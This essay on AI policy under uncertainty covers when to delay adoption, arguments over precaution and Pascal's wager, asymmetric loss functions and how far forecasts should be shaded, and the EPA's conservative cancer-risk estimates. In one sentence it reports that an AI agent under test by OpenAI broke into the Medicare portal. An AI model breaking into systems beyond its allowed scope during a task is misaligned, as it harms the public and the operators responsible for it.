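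Waiting can still be a mistake. If the first year's benefits were above 40 million, the government should publish at once. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* also stresses that delay gains nothing if it brings no new information.

Acting and waiting can both be irreversible. In the OECD's example of climate change, a government can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but it can't reverse the warming if it waits. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, reports that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more in environmental policy than the irreversibility of the damage. Preserving option value therefore means choosing whichever option leaves more room to change course, which isn't always the more cautious one.

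### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to technologies such as AI. In its model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage is proportional to its capabilities, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

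The worked example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster ever happens. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it does, half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would lower the probability only to about 8%. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and expand slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves at 3.8%.

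Faster growth slows adoption partly because it raises the cost of being unable to switch back. It also makes future output larger, so a few years' delay matters less by comparison. The model discounts future amounts at 4% a year, so a permanent harm that starts at 1 million a year would have a present value of about 71 million if it grew at 2.6% a year, and 500 million if it grew at 3.8%. A planner who underestimated growth could therefore badly underestimate the cost of being unable to switch back.

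The same calculation shows how sensitive the result is to the gap between the growth rate and the discount rate. The model doesn't work when growth exceeds the discount rate. METR's time horizons grow far faster than 4% a year, but they measure the length of tasks, not economic output, so they can't go directly into the model.

The most important assumption is that a disaster would do more damage than the technology's output is worth. If the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption, so a planner who underestimates growth will adopt too slowly. With large damage, the same error eventually makes the planner adopt too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

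### Learning from tests and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms at the same speed however many people use the technology. Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the answer can change if some harms appear only when people use the technology. He compares this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harms before anyone adopts it.

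Suppose an AI product would bring benefits of 10 million a year for two years, but would also do 30 million of damage a year if it proved harmful. A regulator puts the chance of harm at 35%, which makes the expected net loss 0.5 million a year. A regulator who expected to learn nothing more about the risk would ban the product.

Now suppose a year of full use would reveal any harm and the regulator could then withdraw the product. Ignoring discounting, allowing the product would lose 0.5 million on average in the first year but gain 6.5 million on average in the second, because there is a 65% chance that it is safe and can stay on the market. The regulator should therefore allow it. If laboratory tests could find the harm just as reliably in a year, the regulator should wait for them, because it would gain the same 6.5 million without the expected loss in the first year.

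If nobody could withdraw the product, full use from the start would lose 1 million on average. But releasing it to half the market would gain 1 million, even though in Gans's model a half-sized trial has only half the chance of revealing a harm. So even a pessimist, meaning a regulator who would reject the product on current evidence, might want a limited trial when the choice is irreversible. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best initial speed of adoption in the model, both for pessimists and for optimists, who would allow the product on current evidence.

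| | Use reveals harms | Laboratory tests reveal harms |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Faster | No change |
| Adoption is irreversible | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Which column applies depends on the harm. Testers can measure whether a model can break into a computer without putting it on sale. They can't easily find out how AI tutors affect a generation of pupils. Gans points out that people change their behaviour in response to a technology, and that its short-term effects may differ from its long-term ones. A government could therefore reasonably be slow to allow models that are good at hacking and quick to try AI tutors. Laboratory tests can also do damage outside the laboratory, as when the agent OpenAI was testing broke into the Medicare portal.

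### The case that underestimates are harder to undo

Capabilities keep growing while a late agency catches up, so it has to prepare for more than it would have if it had started on time. An agency that prepared too early can stop hiring as soon as it sees that progress has slowed. It won't recover the money it has spent, but it won't lose much more.

Extra money can't fully make up for the lost time, and some of the damage may be permanent. A government can't recall stolen weapon designs or bring back hospital patients who die in a cyberattack.

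Rare disasters make the average loss from starting late much larger than the typical loss. If nine out of ten late starts cost 10 million each and the tenth costs 1 billion, the average is 109 million. A minister who had seen only a few late starts would probably underestimate that average.

But overestimates can do lasting harm too, such as deaths from a delayed medical treatment or a badly designed law that outlasts the fear behind it. If a harm shows up only in use, a government that bans a safe product never gets the evidence that the product was safe, so the overestimate can go uncorrected. These harms come mostly from bans and strict rules, though, and a government that responds to a high estimate by hiring testers avoids them.

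### Pascal's wager and the burden of proof

If a disaster is bad enough, a remote chance of it can be used to justify almost anything. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against similar reasoning about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. If human extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, preventing it will always come first, however unlikely it is. Even if the loss is finite, a 1% chance of billions of deaths would justify drastic measures, so it matters greatly whether the true figure is 1% or 0.01%.

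Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can tell which error is harder to undo. No past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI to provide a base rate, and no theory gives a probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the more worried AI experts gave estimates of this risk at least 100 times as high as those of the less worried superforecasters. A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if a forecaster never gave a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events, it could take around a hundred million forecasts to show that they were less accurate than a perfect forecaster.

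One reply is that the case for keeping options open doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or unlimited losses. In the example of the model weights, harm was as likely as not and would cost 80 million. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Their objection is therefore much weaker against estimates of capability growth than against estimates of extinction risk. It still applies when a government combines a sound growth forecast with a guess about catastrophe to justify a drastic measure.

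Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. A democratic government must be able to explain its restrictions to the people they disadvantage, such as companies that use open models, and giving a probability without explaining it isn't enough. Critics of restrictions therefore don't have to show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply the same scrutiny to low estimates if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

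The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, holds that the people proposing a potentially harmful activity should have to show that it is safe. This is a strong form of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harms before they have proof.

Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. A regulator who blocks a new medicine protects people from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. If the principle forbids every step that might cause harm, it forbids both approving the medicine and blocking it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they dislike losses more than they value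 equal gains, and fear new dangers more than familiar ones.

His argument also counts against a rule that favours inaction until someone proves a danger, because inaction harms people too. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their rule is about when government power is legitimate, not only about counting harms. That answer works better as an objection to a ban on open models than to a government testing team, which restricts nobody's freedom.

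Sunstein accepts that spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster can make sense as a kind of insurance. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, go further and look for conditions in which economic theory supports precaution, which they connect to irreversibility and the prospect of better information. This partly answers Sunstein, because even if every choice carries risks, some choices are easier to correct after learning more.

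Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. A reader replied under their essay that the risk could also be high, so governments should check that their policies would work in that case too. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions on AI development would increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk reliably.

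### Why there is no single cost ratio

Whether an underestimate does more harm than an overestimate depends on what the government would do with the estimate. Nobody has measured most of the harms in this table, so the entries are rough judgments.

| Measure | Cost of having it if growth proves slow | Cost of lacking it if growth proves fast | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
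| Testing capacity | Salaries and equipment, partly offset by tests of current systems | Officials depend on developers' own tests while they recruit | Easily, by cutting the budget |
| Incident reporting | Some paperwork for companies and officials | Officials learn of dangerous behaviour late or never | Fairly easily |
| Whistleblower protection | A few legal disputes | Employees who see a danger may keep quiet | Fairly easily |
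| Licensing | Delayed products and an advantage for large firms | Developers can sell dangerous systems that nobody outside has checked | With difficulty, once firms and officials have organised around it |
| Limits on development | Lost benefits, and researchers who move abroad or change fields | Developers may build systems that nobody can control | Quickly in law, but without recovering the lost time |

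Testing capacity, incident reporting and whistleblower protection cost little if growth is slow, so a government can justify them even if it thinks fast growth unlikely. Limits on development could prevent the greatest harm but would also waste the most if the fear proved mistaken, so a government needs much stronger evidence to justify them.

The cost ratio can change even when the list of measures stays the same. Suppose an incident-reporting system costs 1 million and would prevent 50 million of damage if growth is fast, while licensing costs 60 million and would prevent 200 million. Under the cost-loss rule, the reporting system is worthwhile if the chance of fast growth exceeds 2%, and licensing if it exceeds 30%.

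If the true chance is 20%, the government should set up the reporting system but not the licensing. An estimate of 35% would lead it to introduce licensing as well, at an average net loss of 20 million, while an estimate of 5% would not change its decision. If the true chance is 35%, the government would fail to introduce licensing if it estimated 20%, at an average net loss of 10 million, while an estimate of 50% would not change its decision. All four errors are 15 percentage points, but only the overestimate is costly in the first case and only the underestimate in the second.

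Governments can also design measures to be easier to undo. Legislators could make a licensing law expire unless they vote to renew it. They could also pass the law now but have it take effect only when tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability. That would finish the slow legislative work early without making companies pay for licences before the danger is real. Acemoglu and Lensman analyse a related policy that keeps a new technology out of the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until a set date but lets other sectors adopt it. In their model, a well-chosen version of this policy always does better than no regulation if firms bear only part of the damage they cause.

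### Planning for several dates

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes between measures that are useful whenever powerful AI arrives and bets that make sense only if it arrives soon. He puts independent testing, better monitoring of AI's economic effects and stronger security at AI companies in the first group. He also includes investment in chip factories and electricity generation, which is more doubtful. The inflated demand forecasts in Texas show how a government could end up with power plants it doesn't need, and AI companies such as Clark's would benefit from cheaper power and chips in any case.

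Clark thinks these measures would almost certainly be insufficient if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. He was therefore considering whether to support bets he might later regret, such as publicising a specific way criminals could misuse AI. This might persuade ministers to act, but if the misuse never happened, they might take the next warning less seriously. The publicity could also give criminals the idea.

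The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should plan around a single date. He forecasts transformative AI, loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but he gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. Even Kokotajlo, known for expecting fast progress, gives a range from 2027 to beyond 2050 for AI that matches top experts at almost every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it arrives outside that range.

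Ord thinks ministers could misuse this uncertainty by choosing whichever date suits them. He compares ministers who do this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are happening, when only crude emergency measures are left.

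Ord recommends that governments hedge by preparing somewhat more for the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because they are least prepared for it. But slow projects can still be worthwhile. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps about 80% of its expected value. A university course that trains AI auditors could easily be worthwhile even after that reduction.

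Ord thinks most governments prepare too little for AI arriving early, while AI safety specialists may prepare too little for it arriving late. How much extra weight governments should give to the early dates depends on what they would lose by being unprepared and how much of their effort would still be useful if AI arrived late, but Ord doesn't calculate this weight.

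## How would a loss function set the size of the bias?

A loss function could quantify the extra weight that Ord wants governments to give to early dates. An agency would estimate the probability of each outcome and the loss from each error, then find the forecast with the lowest average loss. The bias is the difference between that forecast and the agency's best estimate. The calculation is short, but people disagree about nearly all of its inputs when it is applied to AI.

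### Costs proportional to the error

In 1969, the economist Clive Granger studied forecasting when underestimates and overestimates cause unequal losses. In the simplest case, the loss is u for each unit of underestimation and v for each unit of overestimation, so doubling an error doubles the loss. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) extended Granger's work and derived the best forecast for this case.

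Suppose an agency has a provisional forecast and wonders whether to raise it slightly. Let F be the probability that growth turns out no higher than the forecast. If growth turns out higher, which has probability 1 − F, raising the forecast saves u per unit. Otherwise it costs v per unit. The average saving is u(1 − F) and the average cost is vF, so the agency should keep raising the forecast until the two are equal:

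u(1 − F) = vF, which gives F = u/(u + v)

For any continuous distribution of growth, the best forecast is therefore a quantile, the value that growth has a u/(u + v) probability of not exceeding. If an underestimate causes four times the loss of an overestimate of the same size, that probability is 4/5, so the agency should publish the 80th percentile. If the losses are equal, it should publish the median.

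Suppose an agency's best estimate is that the time horizon will double five times in two years, which is 32-fold growth. It describes its uncertainty with a normal distribution with a mean of 5 doublings and a standard deviation of 1.5. That gives an 80% chance of between 3.1 and 6.9 doublings, or a doubling time of roughly three and a half to eight months.

At a cost ratio of 4 to 1, the agency should publish the 80th percentile, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. That is 5 + 0.84 × 1.5, or about 6.3 doublings, and gives a time horizon 2.4 times as long as its central estimate. At 9 to 1, it should publish the 90th percentile, about 6.9 doublings, which gives a time horizon 3.8 times as long as the central estimate.

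If an overestimate costs 10 million per doubling of error and an underestimate costs 40 million, publishing a forecast of 6.3 doublings instead of 5 cuts the average cost from about 30 million to 21 million. But that forecast will be too high four times out of five. If underestimates cost nine times as much as overestimates, the forecast with the lowest average cost will be too high nine times out of ten.

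### More uncertainty, more shading

How far the agency would shade its estimate depends on its uncertainty as well as the cost ratio. This table shows the time horizon it would publish as a multiple of its central estimate.

| Standard deviation, in doublings | Cost ratio 2 to 1 | Cost ratio 4 to 1 | Cost ratio 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 14 |

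Two agencies with the same best estimate and the same view of the costs could therefore publish very different numbers, and the agency that knew less would publish the higher one.

An agency also has to adjust its shading as its uncertainty changes. Granger found that the best forecast is the mean plus a constant, but Christoffersen and Diebold point out that this assumes constant uncertainty. They show that a fixed correction can do worse than none when uncertainty is unusually low. In the AI example, suppose better tests cut the standard deviation to 0.5 doublings. With losses weighted 4 to 1, the right shading falls from 1.3 doublings to 0.4. If the agency kept adding 1.3, its average loss would be about 27% higher than with no shading.

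### When large errors are disproportionately costly

Costs may grow faster than the error. An agency one doubling behind might manage with its existing tests and some overtime, while one four doublings behind might have no relevant tests. The linear-exponential (LINEX) loss function describes costs of this kind. Hal Varian introduced it in a 1974 paper on valuing property, and Arnold Zellner applied it to statistical estimation and prediction in 1986.

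If x is actual growth minus forecast growth, measured in doublings, the LINEX loss is k[exp(ax) − ax − 1]. The constant k sets the scale, and a sets how much the loss differs between underestimates and overestimates of the same size. When a is positive, the loss from an underestimate grows roughly exponentially, while the loss from an overestimate grows roughly in proportion to its size. The ratio between the two losses therefore increases with the size of the error. With a = 1, the loss from underestimating by one doubling is about twice the loss from overestimating by one, and the loss from underestimating by three is about eight times the loss from overestimating by three.

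Raising the forecast slightly now saves exp(ax) for every 1 it costs, apart from a common factor. The average cost is lowest when the average of exp(ax) is exactly 1. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a forecast f, that average is exp(a(μ − f) + a²σ²/2). It equals 1 when

f = μ + aσ²/2

The best forecast is the mean plus half the asymmetry parameter times the variance. In the AI example the variance is 2.25, so with a = 1 the agency should publish about 6.1 doublings. Uncertainty matters more here than when costs are proportional. If the standard deviation doubled to 3, the shading would quadruple to 4.5 doublings, and the published time horizon would be about 23 times as long as the central estimate.

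Some apparent shading may only reflect the choice of unit. Because doublings compound, the fastest outcomes pull the average growth factor above the median. In the example, the median growth is 32-fold, but the average is about 55-fold. An agency that publishes the average as its forecast would report 55-fold without shading anything. An agency that measures growth in doublings and applies a LINEX loss with a = 0.69 would publish the same number. Quantiles avoid this confusion because the 80th percentile is the same outcome whether the agency counts in doublings or in hours.

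### Disputed costs

Companies that sell or act on forecasts have used these methods with some success. A car-leasing company has to predict what a car will be worth when the customer returns it. If it guesses too high, it sets the monthly payment too low and may lose money. *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions* (Dress, Lessmann and von Mettenheim, 2017) assumed that overestimates cost twice as much as underestimates. Allowing for this asymmetry cut the cost of decisions by about 8% compared with the best conventional method. For a normal distribution, the formula for proportional costs gives a similar saving of 9%.

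A government has no accounts for the cost of being unprepared for AI, so it can't check its assumed cost ratio the way a leasing company can. The ratio also differs from one measure to another and can change over time. In *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems*, Hernández-Orallo (2012) gives the example of a retailer whose excess stock becomes more costly as the warehouse fills up, so the ratio may change every week or even every day. He therefore prefers adjusting an existing forecast to current costs over building one set of costs into the model. Dress and colleagues found that building the costs in worked better than lowering the forecast afterwards, but their cost ratio stayed fixed. An agency with a full probability distribution doesn't have to choose between the two methods, because it can read off a different quantile whenever the costs change.

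Mistaking which error is costlier can do much more damage than misjudging how much costlier it is. In the AI example, suppose the true ratio is 4 to 1 but the agency uses 9 to 1. Its average cost is 23 million instead of the best possible 21 million, still well below the 30 million it would pay without shading. Now suppose overestimates are actually the costlier error, at 40 million per doubling against 10 million for underestimates. Shading upwards for a ratio of 4 to 1 then costs 59 million on average, about twice as much as not shading. Officials who agree that underestimates are several times costlier don't need to settle the exact ratio, but the formula can't resolve a disagreement about which error is costlier.

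### Disputed distributions and heavy tails

The formula also needs a probability distribution, and disagreement about that can matter more than disagreement about costs. The UN panel's range runs from a doubling time of seven months, which gives about 3.4 doublings in two years, to one of four months, which gives 6. Suppose advisers are divided between these two views, each with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the cost ratio is 4 to 1. If the agency gives the fast view a weight of 10%, the formula's answer, the 80th percentile, is 4.0 doublings. If it gives the fast view 30%, the answer rises to 5.8, a time horizon more than three times as long. With the weight at 30%, raising the cost ratio from 4 to 9 would add only another 0.4 doublings.

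The agency has no neutral way to choose between 10% and 30%. An official who wanted a high number could get one by giving the fast view more weight, without ever mentioning costs.

Heavy tails, meaning larger probabilities of extreme outcomes than in a normal distribution, cause a worse problem. Christoffersen and Diebold note that their LINEX formula depends on a normal distribution. If the agency in the original example adds a 1% chance of 12 doublings in two years, or one every two months, its best forecast under LINEX with a = 1 rises from 6.1 doublings to 7.6. If the 1% chance is of 15 doublings instead, the best forecast is 10.4. Hardly anyone could defend choosing 15 over 12 or the reverse, yet choosing 15 makes the published time horizon almost seven times as long. With some heavy-tailed distributions, the average LINEX loss is infinite whatever the agency publishes, so there is no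 best forecast.

The best forecast is less sensitive to unlikely extremes when costs are proportional to the error. At a cost ratio of 4 to 1, adding the same 1% chance of an extreme outcome moves the best forecast only from 6.26 to 6.31 doublings, whether that outcome is 12 or 15 doublings. This protection weakens as the cost ratio rises. At 999 to 1, the agency needs the 99.9th percentile, which is 9.6 doublings for the normal distribution. For a heavier-tailed distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (a Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it is 13.8 doublings, a time horizon about 18 times as long. Nobody could check which distribution is right without thousands of two-year forecasts. The worry about Pascal's wager comes from the same arithmetic, because treating a loss as almost unlimited makes the best forecast depend on the part of the distribution that nobody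 can observe.

### Inferring a forecaster's costs from its errors

Economists have also inferred a forecaster's loss function from its record. If a forecaster makes good use of the evidence but adjusts its estimates for losses proportional to the size of the error, the ratio of those losses can be calculated from how often its estimates are too high. A forecaster whose estimates turn out too high 80% of the time has acted as if an underestimate were four times as bad as an overestimate of the same size.

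Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used a loss function in which costs grow with the square of the error. They studied 108 professional forecasters who had each predicted the growth of American output, in current prices, for at least 20 quarters. Of these, 90 predicted too little growth on average. If overestimates and underestimates cost the same, such a bias looks irrational, and a standard test rejected unbiased forecasting for 29 of the forecasters at the 5% level. When the economists allowed for unequal costs, most versions of the test rejected rational forecasting in only about 5% of cases, the rate expected by chance.

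The implied asymmetry was modest. Most forecasters had behaved as if predicting too much growth was at least as bad as predicting too little, but at most a little over twice as bad. Employers may matter, since the asymmetry was smaller for academics than for forecasters in banks and industry, but that comparison included only six academics.

Official forecasts show a similar pattern. The same three economists examined IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. Once they allowed for unequal costs, they could rarely reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were rational. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) cites other studies that found signs of unequal costs in forecasts by European institutions.

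These results show that shading could explain the errors, but not that anyone shaded. Elliott and colleagues say their test has little power to detect poor use of information in records as short as those of individual forecasters. Grolmusz (2023) describes "a serious identification problem" in how the three economists' method estimates the degree of asymmetry. Patton and Timmermann show that when the forecaster's loss function is unknown, testing the forecasts requires assumptions about the data instead. With a flexible enough loss function, almost any record can look sensible. For example, even the US Federal Reserve's internal output forecasts appear fully rational if the loss from an error may also depend on the outcome.

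Deliberate shading and a faulty model can look the same from outside. Suppose one AI agency has a sound model that gives 5 doublings and shades its forecast up to 6.3, while another never shades but has a faulty model that gives 6.3. Both publish the same number, and both will be too high about 80% of the time. Shading can also cancel out a model's error. An agency whose model is 1.3 doublings too low, and which shades upwards by 1.3, will have a record that looks unbiased. Elliott and colleagues show that standard tests can miss large faults for this reason.

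One way to tell shading from a fault in a model is to check whether the bias shrinks when the agency's uncertainty falls. Shading should shrink, while a fault would probably stay the same size. The test used by Elliott and colleagues relies on a related idea, that if a forecaster uses information well, its errors should imply the same cost ratio whichever piece of information the researcher checks them against. But both checks need a long record. Ten separate two-year forecasts take 20 years, and even an agency that leaned neither way would be too high in at least eight of the ten about 5% of the time. Outsiders could learn more, and much sooner, if the agency disclosed its unshaded estimate.

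### Do scoring rules push risk estimates upwards?

A forecaster might also shade its forecasts because of how others score them. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this incentive inflates estimates of extinction risk from AI. Many forecasting competitions use the logarithmic score, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who gives a high probability to an event that doesn't happen receives a much smaller one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with only a range of probabilities in mind should report the higher end.

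Under a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score, forecasters get the lowest average penalty by reporting the true probability, so they have no reason to bias their forecasts. If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q, the average logarithmic penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p. A forecaster who is unsure about p can use its average instead, because the average penalty is linear in p.

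Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The overall risk is then 5%, and the average penalties are as follows.

| Reported probability | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.199 |
| 9% | 0.210 |

Reporting the top of the range is a mistake, though a smaller one than reporting the bottom. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that the incentive is to report the mean of the range, and add that the median might be closer to people's intuitive idea of a true belief.

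This weaker point has some merit when the range covers several orders of magnitude. If a forecaster finds risks of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible, the mean is 2.8% while the median is about 0.5%. The score rewards reporting the mean, which a reader might mistake for a typical guess, although almost all of it comes from the 10% possibility. But a ministry needs the mean to apply the cost-loss rule, so reporting it isn't shading.

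The argument also doesn't explain the estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, on which Narayanan and Kapoor focus. They note that the tournament rewarded long-range forecasts for matching other people's forecasts, since nobody could wait until 2100 to score them. This might lead people to copy one another, but it gives them no particular reason to make high estimates.

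Proper rules can still treat wrong forecasts unequally. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, point out that a proper rule guarantees the best average score for the true distribution, but forecasters seldom know that distribution. They studied which mistakes common rules penalise more. For the rate of a rare event that follows a Poisson distribution, the logarithmic score penalises an estimate that is too high by some factor more than one that is too low by the same factor. Similarly, if the true risk is 5%, reporting 10% adds more to the average penalty than reporting 2.5%. Reporting 1% was worse than reporting 9% in the example above, where the errors were equal in percentage points. So the logarithmic score doesn't always penalise low estimates more.

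The bias that Buchweitz and colleagues found most often in the logarithmic score favors forecasts that are too wide over ones that are too narrow. Among normal forecasts with the right mean, one with twice the true variance scores better than one with half of it. The reverse is true under another common rule, the continuous ranked probability score. Among ten leading teams that forecast American Covid-19 deaths, the four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the other rule.

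An agency that used the logarithmic score to choose its AI forecasters might therefore choose ones who were too uncertain. If it then shaded their forecasts, it would shade them too much. If the forecasters in the original example reported twice the true variance, a cost ratio of 4 to 1 would make the published time horizon 3.4 times as long as the central estimate instead of 2.4 times, even though nobody had exaggerated the expected growth.

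A government that fears underestimates can penalise them more heavily without giving forecasters a reason to bias their reports. Iacopini and colleagues designed a scoring rule that penalises errors in one direction more heavily but remains strictly proper, so forecasters still do best by reporting the distribution they believe. This works only if they report the whole distribution. A forecaster who may give just one number, and who loses four times as much for each unit too low as for each unit too high, should report the 80th percentile of their distribution.

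## What happened when other official bodies biased their estimates?

Regulators have overstated cancer risks, a finance ministry has understated its surpluses, and defence planners have prepared for stronger enemies than they expected, usually without a formula for setting the bias. These biases caused the most trouble when officials applied them at several stages, so that nobody could tell how large the total bias was.

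### Cancer risks at the Environmental Protection Agency

In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "plausible upper bound" on how much cancer a chemical caused, rather than its best estimate. The true risk would almost certainly not exceed this bound. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how EPA staff arrived at it.

The staff estimated how much of a chemical escaped into the environment, how much of it people took in and how much cancer each unit caused. They leaned towards high figures at every stage. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and that new dyes would stay in use for 40 years, when the average was less than a third of that. They assumed that the most exposed person spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. In animal tests, they used the most sensitive strain and counted benign tumours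 as well as malignant ones. They also converted doses from animals to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk to people about 13-fold when the data came from mice.

Each choice was defensible, but the effects multiplied. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each factor at twice its expected value, their estimate will be 32 times the expected risk. For one dry-cleaning chemical, analysts tried two plausible values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Under its normal procedure, the EPA would have chosen the highest.

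The agency's political leaders knew they were getting upper bounds. But Nichols and Zeckhauser report that staff rarely told them the most likely figure or the range, and that few people realised how many cautious steps went into each estimate. A leader who wanted to undo the caution couldn't have known by what factor to reduce the estimate.

Uneven caution also led assessors to rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If farmers can use either as a pesticide, a regulator who trusts the estimates will ban B and push farmers towards A, the more dangerous chemical.

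Something similar nearly happened when the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1985. The agency thought the change might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease among middle-aged men. Critics objected that it could increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the risk from benzene by extrapolating from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million down to concentrations of a few parts per billion. For lead, it had counted only harms that researchers had observed at or near current exposures, and had left women out of the estimate of deaths. Comparing the two estimates therefore overstated the danger of benzene relative to lead. The lead limit survived because even the inflated estimate for benzene from petrol stations was below four cancers a year, and because further analysis suggested that the change would reduce benzene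 overall.

Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the government was spending too much on cancer risks compared with other dangers. They cited a review that found cancer rules cost much more per life saved than safety rules did. But they conceded it was an open question whether cautious estimates had raised or lowered the total risk to the public.

They recommended using the expected value instead. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. That is a fifth of the cautious figure but almost twice the most likely one. People who find cancer especially dreadful can give more weight to preventing it when they choose a policy, without overstating how common it is. The regulator then allows for the unequal consequences of errors only once, when making the decision.

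### Finkel's defence of high estimates

The risk analyst Adam Finkel replied that critics who wanted "best" estimates were also making value judgements. In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), he pointed out that publishing the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate, the same ratio as in the quantile rule. Publishing the median treats the two errors as equally bad. Publishing the most likely value treats every error alike, however large. Regulators who choose one of these lower figures usually don't state the value judgement behind it.

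His other main argument concerns skewed risks, for which the highest possible values are much further from the middle than the lowest ones. Suppose the best estimate is one death a year, but there is a 20% chance that the true figure is 0.1 and a 20% chance that it is 10. The average is then 2.6, although the most likely figure is still one. In a short version of his article for Resources for the Future, Finkel cites a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes in which the average radon level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of the homes were above that level. An estimate can therefore look exaggerated, because the truth is probably lower, and still be no higher than the average.

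Finkel also thought that critics had exaggerated how fast caution compounds. The critics argued that if an assessor multiplies five estimates, each with a 5% chance of being too low, the product has only a 1 in 3 million chance of being too low. But that is the chance that all five estimates are too low, and the product can be too low even when only one of them is, if it is low enough to outweigh the rest. If the five uncertainties are independent, equally wide and lognormal (a common skewed distribution), the chance that the product is too low is about 1 in 8,500. For three estimates, Finkel put it at about 1 in 500.

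This corrects the critics' probabilities but doesn't affect the 32-fold example. When factors are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, so doubling five of them multiplies the expected risk by 32. Finkel's better answer is that when uncertainty is very wide, even the 95th percentile may be below the expected value. In his example, each of three factors could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and the expected risk is about four times the overall 95th percentile.

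Some of the EPA's methods weren't cautious. Its assessments generally ignored differences in people's susceptibility to cancer, and they often left out indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals from a hot shower. For vinyl chloride, extrapolating from high doses gave an estimate nine times lower than extrapolating from low ones. Finkel also cites a comparison of estimates based on animals with cancers observed in people. The cautious methods came fairly close on average, but researchers could make this comparison for only about two dozen substances.

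So removing a cautious step can make the total less accurate, if that step was making up for something the assessors had left out. It can also hide a change of policy. In 1987 the EPA cut its estimate of the danger of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of about nine. The agency used a new model of how bodies process the chemical, with a single best value for each of 46 biological quantities, so the scientific update also replaced a cautious estimate with a central one. When two government scientists let those quantities vary over plausible ranges, the new 95th percentile was about 1.5 times the EPA's original estimate.

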